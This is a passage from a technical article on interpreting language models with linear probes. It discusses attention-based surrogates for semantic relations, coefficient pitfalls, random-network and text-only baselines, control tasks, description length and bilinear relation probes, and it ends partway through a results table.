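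Charpentier and colleagues found some heads whose scores mainly signalled that two words had no relation. Only the differences between a head's coefficients affect the predictions, so a coefficient of 1 for "no relation" and 0 for the other 17 classes is equivalent to 0 for "no relation" and −1 for the other 17. Such a head can therefore be described equally well as detecting unrelated words or as ruling out every relation to the same degree.

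Either way, the head helps the surrogate without distinguishing one meaning from another. Its scores may not depend on meaning at all. Directly related words are often close together, so a head whose scores rose with the distance between words would also help predict "no relation". A researcher could check this by adding distance as a separate input and seeing whether the head's coefficients shrink.

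They also found that the most informative heads were in the middle layers. This only partly matches the study of facts in BERT, where layers 4 and 10 of 12 stood out, but the two studies used different networks, relations and signals.

### The scores that GPT-2 discards

Charpentier and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2. The surrogate scored 0.44 with the causal mask in place and 0.56 when they also gave it the scores that the mask normally hides. This increase closed two thirds of the gap to RoBERTa.

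The hidden scores exist because of how GPT-2 computes attention. In "The dog chased the cat", the model needs a query vector for "dog" to compare it with "The", and a key vector for "chased" so that later words can attend to it. Multiplying these two vectors gives a score from "dog" to "chased". Standard software calculates this score along with all the others, but the mask discards it before the softmax, so nothing later in the network depends on it.

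The 0.56 is therefore better understood as evidence about what GPT-2's hidden states contain than as a measure of what its attention does. The query and key vectors are computed from those states and contain information the model uses, but the surrogate also received comparisons between them that the model never makes. A large coefficient on one of these masked scores would be easy to misread as a sign that the head tracks agents, when the head passes nothing from the later word to the earlier one.

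The 0.44 is the fairer figure for GPT-2's attention, but its gap from RoBERTa's 0.62 doesn't show that GPT-2 encodes less about meaning. The GPT-2 surrogate received attention scores in only one direction, and GPT-2's hidden state for "dog" can't reflect a verb that comes later. Training a surrogate on one direction of RoBERTa's scores would show how much of the gap comes from the missing inputs.

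RoBERTa's result has a milder version of the same problem, because raw scores include each token's average score, which the network never uses.

### Agents or subjects?

Charpentier and colleagues report no syntactic baseline, so their scores don't show how much the surrogate learned about meaning beyond grammar. An agent is often the subject of the verb, and a patient its object. AMR takes its ARG0 and ARG1 labels, roughly agent and patient, from PropBank, a collection of newspaper sentences with semantic roles marked by hand. Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury found in *The Proposition Bank* that, leaving out passives, 96.9% of the words or phrases labelled Arg0 were subjects, and 79.0% of subjects were labelled Arg0.

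These figures are enough to score a rule that labels every subject as Arg0. Its precision is 0.790 and its recall 0.969, so its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.790 \times 0.969}{0.790 + 0.969} \approx 0.87$$

This is higher than the surrogate's 0.74, but the rule's task was easier because it used hand-checked grammar, was not tested on passives and did not have to separate related words from unrelated ones. The matching rule for objects has a lower F1 score of 0.64. Although 84.0% of objects were Arg1, only 51.7% of Arg1s were objects. Grammar alone would therefore make agents easier to recognise than patients, so the surrogate's success with agents is not evidence that it used meaning.

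Attention does contain the grammatical information. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) found particular heads in BERT and RoBERTa that marked subjects and objects much more accurately than an untrained network or a rule based on position. Syntax could also explain why the middle layers stood out, since GPT-2's attention matches grammatical dependencies most closely there (*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, 2019).

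A network can also attend to the subject without making much use of the subject's role. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) reports that one head in the smallest GPT-2 gave the subject 0.52 of the verb's attention on average. But the model showed no clear sensitivity to who was acting on whom, in either its word predictions or the researchers' probing tests.

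To separate roles from grammar, a researcher needs sentences that put the same role in different grammatical positions. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 such sentences in 12 structures for *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each structure also had a version with the man and woman swapped. For each head in BERT, they recorded 10 attention weights per sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on 10 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

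Some heads captured the roles in structures that the classifier had not seen. This is much better evidence for semantic roles in attention than a high score on ordinary text. The evidence covers only BERT, because the test sometimes needed attention to later words and Denning and colleagues did not use masked scores. They also found little evidence of the roles in the hidden states of any of their four models, which included GPT-2 and Llama 2. The results for BERT's heads make it plausible that Charpentier and colleagues' surrogate picked up roles as well as grammar, but we would need a grammatical baseline or a separate score for passives to tell.

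### Scores on different scales

Even with well-chosen labels and inputs, ranking heads by coefficient can mislead. The simplest reason is that some heads' scores vary more than others'. Suppose head A's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and a coefficient of 0.4, while head B's have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a coefficient of 2. Head B has the larger coefficient, but a change of one standard deviation in its score moves the logit by only 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 5 × 0.4 = 2 for head A.

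The researcher can solve this problem by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its score, or by standardising the scores before training, which is advisable anyway if the surrogate has a penalty.

*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how much scaling can matter. Its example model predicts the wages of 534 people from a 1985 American survey. Union membership has the largest coefficient before scaling, but age, experience and education have the largest coefficients afterward.

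### Heads that overlap

In the same wage data, the coefficients for age and experience are harder to interpret, because neither is useful on its own. Older people in the survey earned more, but the coefficient for age is negative, at −0.031. This is because a coefficient describes a change in one input with the others held fixed, whereas people usually gain a year of experience with each year of age. The coefficient for experience is 0.035, so a year of both raises the prediction by 0.004.

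Attention heads can overlap even more closely. In the earlier example, the coefficients of two identical heads had to sum to 4, and an L2 penalty splits this equally into 2 and 2. Without a penalty, 100 and −96 would give the same predictions, so a head that marks the relation well can get a large negative coefficient.

An L2 penalty prevents such extremes but can make an important group of heads look weak. If ten identical heads share a coefficient of 4, each gets 0.4. A lone head with a coefficient of 1 then ranks first, although together the ten have four times its effect.

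A researcher can detect this kind of instability by refitting the surrogate many times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and checking how much each coefficient varies. In scikit-learn's test on the wage data, the coefficients for age and experience varied in opposite directions, one becoming positive when the other became negative. With age removed, the coefficient for experience was much steadier. For word pairs, the researcher should leave out whole sentences and whole words. Charpentier and colleagues' 375,335 pairs came from far fewer sentences, so leaving out individual pairs would make the coefficients look more stable than they are.

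Sparsity penalties such as L1 reduce the number of heads with nonzero coefficients. But when heads encode overlapping information, which of them keeps a nonzero coefficient can change from one refit to the next, so a head with a coefficient of zero may still encode the relation.

### Heads that cancel noise

A head can also get a large coefficient without carrying any information about the relation. Suppose head 1 responds to the relation but responds three times as strongly to two words being close together, while head 2 responds only to closeness:

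| Word pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 − 3 × head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, close | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Related, far apart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated, close | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated, far apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No threshold on head 1 alone separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Subtracting three times head 2's score from head 1's removes the effect of closeness and separates them perfectly. The surrogate therefore gives head 2 a negative coefficient, larger in magnitude than head 1's, even though head 2's scores are the same for related and unrelated pairs. A reader could easily mistake head 2 for a head that signals "no relation".

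This example is adapted from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013). They warn that a surgeon who relied on the coefficients of a classifier trained on brain recordings might cut out the wrong tissue. Checking a coefficient's sign doesn't help to spot the problem. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel a positive coefficient twice as large as the informative channel's.

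Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes where the signal appears. A surrogate's coefficients are a filter. To convert them into a pattern, they derive the formula

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

*W* contains the coefficients, Σ<sub>x</sub> is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σ<sub>ŝ</sub> is the covariance matrix of the surrogate's outputs. With a single output *ŝ*, such as the log-odds between two classes, the formula gives each head *k* the value

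$$a_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

The output is the last column of the table and has a variance of 0.25. Its covariance is 0.25 with head 1 and 0 with head 2. The coefficients of 1 and −3 therefore become a pattern of 1 and 0, which correctly shows that only head 1 carries the relation. For a surrogate with 18 classes, it is easiest to subtract one class's coefficients from another's and convert the difference into a pattern.

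Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels carried the signal. The coefficients of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. After the correction, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

The simulation also shows why the other remedies are not enough. Refitting would not have exposed the misleading coefficients, because they were consistently large on channels that contained only the distracting signal. Sparsity doesn't solve the problem either, because dropping a channel that the surrogate uses to cancel noise would make its predictions worse. Switching to another explanation tool may not help. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that common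 methods for scoring the importance of inputs have the same weakness.

Recent work on language models suggests that coefficients and patterns differ greatly in practice. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 linear surrogates on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The surrogates predicted whether copying a state from the model's written reasoning into a run without such reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine similarity between the coefficients and the corrected pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

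They also fitted each surrogate five times and compared the two least similar versions. The median similarity was 0.82 and 0.84 for the coefficients, but 0.99 for the patterns. The patterns were almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, which can be computed without training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise prefers the difference of averages to a probe's coefficients for specifying a concept. These studies used hidden states, and the gap may differ in size for attention scores.

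The correction describes the signal that the surrogate extracted, so it is of little use if the surrogate is inaccurate. It also can't separate two properties that occur together. If agents are usually subjects, a head that marks subjects will have a high value in the pattern for agents.

### Dropping groups of heads

Another way to judge heads is to remove some of them from the surrogate's inputs, retrain it and see how far its accuracy falls. Retraining is needed because the old coefficients were fitted to work with the removed heads' scores. The researcher should remove overlapping heads as a group. If ten heads are identical, removing any one of them doesn't lower accuracy, which would make all ten look useless. A whole layer is a good group to start with, since heads in the same layer often behave alike. This test changes only the surrogate, so it doesn't show what would happen if the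 researcher removed the heads from the network itself.

If a surrogate is less accurate without certain heads, it needed them, but they may not carry the relation. In the table above, a surrogate without head 2 can get at most three of the four pairs right, even though head 2 contains nothing about the relation. The pattern gives head 2 a value of zero, so it doesn't show that the head is useful to the surrogate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly argues that judging inputs one at a time is not enough in machine learning generally. A researcher therefore needs both measures, and can describe a head as carrying the relation only if its value in the pattern is high.

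The natural test of Charpentier and colleagues' finding about the middle layers would be to train one surrogate on layers 5 to 8 alone and another on the remaining layers. If the two were about equally accurate, the information would be spread across the network, and the large coefficients in the middle layers would mostly reflect how the original surrogate divided its weight among overlapping heads.

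## Checking that the knowledge comes from pretraining

Even when read correctly, a surrogate's coefficients may reflect something that pretraining did not produce. The surrogate is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn part of the task itself, for instance by memorising which words go with which labels. The sentence also contains clues to the label, such as the distance between two words, that almost any numerical representation preserves. Either the memorisation or these clues could give a surrogate a high score even on an untrained network.

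### Untrained copies of the network

The random-network baseline tests whether the knowledge comes from pretraining. The researcher replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, records the same signal for the same sentences, and trains the same type of surrogate on it. This surrogate's score can't be due to pretraining.

That score is often above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which the standard analysis of the time found that parts of a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotional situations in photographs of people. In the paper's similar experiment on a BERT with random parameters, a simple surrogate trained on the averaged hidden states of 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, better than chance, whether the sentiment was positive. This is probably because an untrained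 network gives a word like "terrible" a similar vector each time, so the average retains some information about which words are in the sentence.

Surrogates are sometimes almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear surrogates to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. Accuracy was 97.2% on the first recurrent layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the embeddings alone are usually enough to predict it.

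A researcher has to decide which parameters to randomise. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers learned about context, while randomising everything measures the effect of pretraining as a whole. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including resetting a single block of the network and using a copy saved partway through training. It also warns that outperforming a random network is a weak test.

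### Baselines that leave out the network

Clark and colleagues' study of grammar in BERT shows how low this bar can be. Their surrogates had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on:

| What the surrogate received | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always choose the next word) | 26% |
| Attention from a random network, with word embeddings | 30% |
| Distance between the words, with word embeddings | 58% |
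| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| BERT's attention, with word embeddings | 77% |

BERT's attention reaches 77%, which is 47 points higher than the random network (30%) but only 19 points higher than the model that had just distance and word embeddings (58%).

The random network did badly partly because its attention didn't show which words were close together. BERT's parameters usually start small, so an untrained copy gives every pair of tokens a similar score and spreads its attention fairly evenly. If all the weights from each word were equal, the surrogate's score for a candidate would depend on the candidate's embedding but not on how it fits the other word. The surrogate could learn that verbs often have words depending on them, but not that "the" belongs to a nearby noun. Trained attention reveals distance, since some of BERT's heads mostly attend to the next or previous token. A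 surrogate can therefore beat the random network just by using trained attention to work out which words are close together.

For semantic relations, the baseline without the network should include distance, part of speech, entity type and static word vectors. Static vectors also come from training on large amounts of text, so if they predict hypernyms as well as BERT's attention does, BERT may still have learned about hypernyms in pretraining. The result would only show that the attention adds nothing to what simpler training on text provides.

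Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the best score possible with simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible with the full input. If a perfect score is possible on Clark and colleagues' task, BERT's attention with embeddings covers (77 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 45% of the range between floor and ceiling. Using the random network's score as the floor would raise this to 67%.

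Garg applied the scale to four well-known studies of language models, computing the floors from the input text. In one of them, surrogates for Llama 2 predicted the locations of places from the model's hidden states. Fragments of the names, two to four characters long, gave an *R*<sup>2</sup> (the share of the variation predicted) of 0.61 for places around the world. The published surrogates did clearly better, covering 63% to 77% of the remaining range. For places in New York City, however, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, which is not good evidence that the model contains a map of the city.

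Another study reported surrogates that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's internal states, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier that used only the conversation's words scored between 0.92 and 0.98. As Garg points out, these similar scores don't show that the model lacks such information. Because the conversations were written to reveal these attributes, the comparison can't establish whether the model has it.

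The most useful case for semantic research is a study of whether models represent the truth of a statement. On statements comparing two numbers, the floor was at least 0.97, so a high score was almost no evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining. When surrogates trained on those statements were tested on Spanish–English translations, the floor fell to 0.49, about the level of guessing, while the published surrogates scored 0.97. Changing the kind of sentence between training and testing removed the clues in the wording. Testing a hypernym surrogate on new words in a new sentence pattern could also remove such clues.

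### Control tasks and selectivity

None of these baselines measures how much the surrogate can memorise from the signal it receives. To measure that, Hewitt and Liang kept the signal but replaced the real labels with random ones. In their control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary has one random label in every sentence, so "walk" might always be labelled an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels in pretraining, so the surrogate has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the surrogate's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

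They also made a control task for grammatical dependencies. Each word got a random rule that linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The results on ELMo's first recurrent layer, in percent, were:

| Task | Surrogate | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
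| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by only 0.1 points but raised the control score by 21.6. Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 units and still got 97.2% accuracy, with a selectivity of 16.6. Choosing a surrogate's size is harder for dependencies, because the larger surrogates really were more accurate. Low selectivity shows only that a surrogate had the capacity to memorise the real task, not that it did.

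High selectivity doesn't show that the information came from pretraining either, since the linear surrogate had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the untrained recurrent layer. The control score depends on the signal as well as the surrogate. With the same linear surrogate, it was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on the second, probably because words are harder to identify from the second layer.

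*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this dependence made selectivity misleading. Its method trains a prompt for the frozen network instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing surrogates on the same signal.

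*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that selectivity penalises memorisation, an important part of knowing a language. The objection has some force for hypernyms, since nobody can deduce from the word "raven" that ravens are birds. But a control task is meant to show whether the surrogate could have done the memorising instead of the network.

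A study of word pairs should assign the random labels to whatever the surrogate might memorise. Giving one label to every pair that ends in "bird" tests whether it can memorise the second noun. Giving each pair its own label, and repeating that label in every sentence that contains the pair, tests whether it can memorise pairs. If the training and test sets share no words, the surrogate can't learn either control and will score close to chance on both. Selectivity then adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy, but the split already rules out memorising words.

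Shuffling the labels separately for every example is a much weaker test. No surrogate can predict arbitrary labels for new examples, however much it can memorise, so the score will be near chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) got this result, but fortunately it also compares its surrogates with a classifier that uses only the text. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) describes Probe-Ably, a software package that assigns random labels to the examples unless the user supplies a control task. A user who relies on this default could easily overestimate selectivity.

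Control tasks can also test whether a surrogate relies on a specific clue. Mehrafarin and Konstas worried that their surrogates for Llama and Qwen might be detecting a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. They shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept any link between position and label. All 50 surrogates in their main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A study of word relations could shuffle labels among pairs of words the same distance apart.

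### Selectivity in the BERT relation study

Chizhikova and colleagues call their surrogates for factual relations selective because both did little or no better than guessing on the random-network baseline. They did not test the surrogates with random labels. From the baseline, they conclude that no significant surface structure of the dataset leaks through the network's layers.

The comparison shows that the labeller depended on something in trained attention, but not what. The labeller could have used trained attention to detect distances, parts of speech or types of entity, which may be harder to detect from an untrained BERT's fairly even attention. The labeller's low score on the untrained network also doesn't show that it couldn't memorise, because that network's attention varied so little.

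A proper control task would keep BERT's trained attention but randomly assign one of the 95 relations to each relation word, such as "mother" or "capital". If the labeller scored well on this task, it could be succeeding on the real one by recognising the relation words. This is worth testing because the training and test data share relation words.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how difficult it was for a surrogate to learn the labels. Two surrogates may both reach 95%, one after a few hundred examples and the other after a hundred thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the labels.

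Suppose the sender has the labels and both people have the network's signals. They divide the examples into blocks. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without any help from a surrogate, which costs log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per label when there are *K* classes. Both people then train the same surrogate on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A correct prediction with high confidence makes a label cheap to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is the online code length:

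$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{N} \sum_{m \in D_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_m \mid x_m)}$$

The examples are divided into *N* blocks. *D<sub>b</sub>* is the set of examples in block *b*, and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of examples in the first block. The surrogate *q*<sub>*b*−1</sub> is trained on all the blocks before *b*. For each example *m*, it takes the signal *x<sub>m</sub>* as input and assigns a probability to the correct label *y<sub>m</sub>*.

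If 1,000 word pairs with two possible labels are divided into blocks of 100, 100 and 800, encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits. If the surrogate gives every correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, each takes 0.32 bits, or 32 for the block. At a probability of 0.9, the last 800 labels take about 122 bits, for a total of 254. For a harder regularity, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.7, which gives a total of 612 bits. With enough further training, both surrogates might reach the same accuracy.

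Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a surrogate that had two hidden layers. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). Code length was correctly greater for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). Accuracy on this layer was misleading in 8 of 10 surrogate settings, while code length was right in all 10.

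They also compared trained and random networks on tasks closer to meaning. One was identifying semantic roles. In another, the surrogate had to classify the relation between two nouns, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in "The shaman cured him with herbs". These are the results for the first layer above the embeddings, with code length in thousands of bits:

| Task | Measure | Embeddings only | Random network | Trained network |
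|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | Accuracy | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Semantic roles | Code length | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Noun relations | Accuracy | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Noun relations | Code length | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

For semantic roles, the effect of pretraining is much clearer in code length than in accuracy. The random network achieves 31% of the trained network's improvement over embeddings in accuracy, but only 9% of its improvement in code length.

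The evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining is weaker for noun relations, where the random network accounts for 69% of the improvement in accuracy and still 58% of the bits saved. The surrogate received only the vectors of the two nouns, but even an untrained recurrent layer mixes neighbouring words into those vectors. The vector for "herbs" would contain a trace of "with", which is a strong clue that the herbs are an instrument. Much of the apparent knowledge about this relation was probably available in the surrounding words. Description length can't remove such clues, because a clue that predicts the label well also makes the code short.

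### Does "contains information" mean anything?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if all these controls were perfect. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label *T* and the representation *R*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A network computes *R* from the sentence *S*, and a result called the data-processing inequality says that computation can't add information about *T*. Therefore

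$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

If different sentences always produce different hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from the states. BERT's hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, and we know this without training a surrogate.

The same reasoning applies to an untrained BERT, whose random parameters are just as unlikely to give two sentences identical states. In this sense, pretraining adds no information about the label. The argument probably extends to attention vectors, since two different sentences would almost never produce the same 144 exact real numbers. It is an especially serious problem for lexical relations because, once the word senses are fixed, the words "raven" and "bird" completely determine whether one is a kind of the other, so even a list of the two words "contains" the answer.

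Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate surrogate they can train. A surrogate's average loss in bits per label can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so a better surrogate gives a closer estimate of the information *R* carries about *T*. On this view, "the representation encodes the structure" and "the surrogate learned the task" are not competing explanations.

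They followed this advice with deep neural surrogates on multilingual BERT in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText, a set of static word vectors, in only five languages. For grammatical relations, it did better in all 11, but by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty.

The part-of-speech results also reveal a weakness in the argument. In theory, BERT's states can't contain less information than static vectors, since they identify the word and its context. Yet BERT's measured advantage was negative in six languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to identify words from BERT's states with limited data. Their experiments, like those of other researchers, measured how easily a surrogate could extract the information. They acknowledge that ease of extraction may be what other researchers care about, and recommend defining it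 rigorously.

### Information that a surrogate can use

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives such a definition, building on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The paper compares a network to a program that decrypts a document. The encrypted and readable versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the readable one is useful to someone without the key. Similarly, a network can make information easier to use without adding any.

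Their definition restricts attention to a chosen family of surrogates *V*, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about the label *Y* is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid R)\right]$$

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty, *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *R*). Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a network processes a sentence, so a trained network can have more of it than an untrained one.

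Conditional probing uses this idea to improve on ordinary baselines. The usual method trains one surrogate on the network's signal, another on a baseline *B*, and subtracts the scores. This can underrate the network. Suppose its signal indicated the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "walk". Most words are not ambiguous, so static embeddings would score higher and the signal would look worthless. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one surrogate on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the signal. The difference estimates

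$$H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

which is what the signal adds to the baseline. In ELMo, ordinary subtraction made the second recurrent layer look clearly poorer in part-of-speech information than the first, at 0.16 bits against 0.20. The conditional figures were 0.20 and 0.22. The second layer had mostly lost information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, the information that went beyond the embeddings likewise lasted into deeper layers than ordinary probing suggested.

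Given this reply, a researcher can still make a useful claim about pretraining, namely that a linear surrogate predicts hypernyms much better from BERT's trained attention than from random attention, and that the trained attention improves on a baseline of word vectors and distance. The data-processing inequality does not make this claim trivial, and the claim could be false.

The unqualified statement that BERT contains knowledge of hypernyms still isn't justified, because the amount of usable information depends on the family of surrogates, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. Pretraining might help a linear surrogate a lot and a deep one hardly at all. Both results would be true, but reporting only the first would be misleading unless the claim was explicitly about linear surrogates.

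Mao, Yu and colleagues argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) that the original problem remains because a surrogate still receives the correct answers in training. They propose training the language model itself with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct, and measuring how much it improves. This avoids teaching the answers through the rewards, but it changes the model's parameters, so it can't replace a surrogate for studying a frozen model.

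### A minimum set of controls

A study of hypernyms in BERT's attention should start with a baseline that doesn't use the network, because this is usually the hardest baseline to beat. It should use the two static word vectors, the distance between the words, their parts of speech and, for named entities, their types. A logistic regression on two concatenated word vectors can't compare the words, so the researcher should also try a more flexible model and keep the better score. A weak baseline would make the attention look more informative than it is.

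The next step is to add the attention weights to these inputs and measure the improvement on the same test examples, using the same type of model with and without the weights. If there is no improvement, the attention may still reflect the relation, but the study provides no evidence that it adds anything to the simple inputs.

The random-network baseline needs several untrained copies with different random parameters, since a single copy might do unusually well or badly. Ideally, one set of copies has only random parameters and another keeps the trained embeddings. If the training and test sets share any words, a control task should give random labels to those words or to whole pairs. For each of these comparisons, one can compute the online code length by retraining the surrogate on growing portions of the data.

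These checks take little computing time once the researcher has stored the signals, because logistic regressions train quickly. The choice of baselines matters more, and Garg recommends making it before looking at any of the surrogate's scores. When several baselines are reasonable, he suggests reporting a series in which each baseline includes the inputs of the one before. For hypernyms, the series could start with distance alone, then add parts of speech, and finally word vectors, so that readers can see which addition removes most of the attention's advantage.

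## Checking that the surrogate learned the relation itself

A surrogate can beat every baseline without having learned the relation in its labels, so it helps to test whether its predictions follow the relation's logic. If "bird" is a hypernym of "raven", then "raven" is a hyponym of "bird", so swapping the words should reverse the prediction. Hypernymy is also transitive, so if "animal" is a hypernym of "bird" and "bird" is a hypernym of "raven", the surrogate should predict that "animal" is a hypernym of "raven". Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, so swapping two synonyms or two opposites should not change the prediction.

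A surrogate that breaks these rules hasn't fully learned the relation, but a surrogate can also follow them without having learned it. Suppose a surrogate scores how general each word is, giving "raven" 1, "bird" 2 and "animal" 3, and predicts "hypernym" whenever the second word has the higher score. Its predictions reverse when the words are swapped, and they are transitive. But it would also predict that "vehicle" is a hypernym of "raven", because "vehicle" is more general. The logical tests therefore need to be combined with well-matched false pairs, in which the second word is more general but isn't a hypernym of the first.

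### The bilinear surrogate

In 2026, Cao and colleagues ran such tests on six relations. Besides hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms and antonyms, they included meronyms (names of parts, as "leg" is to "body") and holonyms (names of wholes). Their surrogate is bilinear. For each relation *r* it learns a matrix *W<sub>r</sub>*, a square table of numbers, and uses it to multiply the hidden states of the two words:

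$$z_r(w, v) = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

A softmax then converts the scores for the six relations, and for a seventh class of unrelated pairs, into probabilities.

Suppose each word *w* and candidate hypernym *v* is represented by two numbers. One possible matrix for hypernymy gives the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>. Let "raven" be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 1) and "animal" (0, 1). The score for raven/bird is 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, and for bird/raven it is 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. The scores for bird/animal and raven/animal are both 1. If a positive score means "hypernym", this surrogate gets the direction of raven/bird right, as well as the chain from raven to bird to animal.

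Geometrically, once the first word is fixed, the matrix defines a boundary through the space of hidden states, and the second word's score depends on which side of the boundary it is on and how far away. In the example, the boundary for "raven" separates words whose second number is positive from the rest, while "bird" has a different boundary. Cao and colleagues hypothesize that each word's hypernyms lie together in one region, its parts in another, and so on, with flat boundaries between the regions.

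This form can represent direction perfectly. If the matrix for hyponymy is the transpose of the matrix for hypernymy, the score for bird/raven as a hyponym pair always equals the score for raven/bird as a hypernym pair. For synonymy and antonymy, a symmetric matrix gives a pair the same score in either order. Training doesn't force the matrices to have these properties, so a surrogate that respects direction must have learned to do so.

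However, the surrogate is large, so a person can interpret its geometry but not its individual numbers. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the surrogate's seven matrices contain about 117 million, more than the number of parameters in BERT-base.

### Six relations in three language models

Cao and colleagues took hidden states from the final layers of three models. ModernBERT is an updated relative of BERT, LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model that gradually fills in masked text, and Llama 3.1 8B predicts one token after another. They used fastText's static word vectors for comparison.

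The training and test sets used separate vocabularies, and the two words of each pair came from different sentences. The training set also excluded examples that would reveal the relations' logical properties. It had only direct pairs, such as robin/bird and bird/animal, not indirect ones such as robin/animal. If it contained robin/bird as a hypernym pair, it could not also contain bird/robin as a hyponym pair.

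These are the F1 scores after subtracting those of surrogates trained on random vectors:

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonym | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
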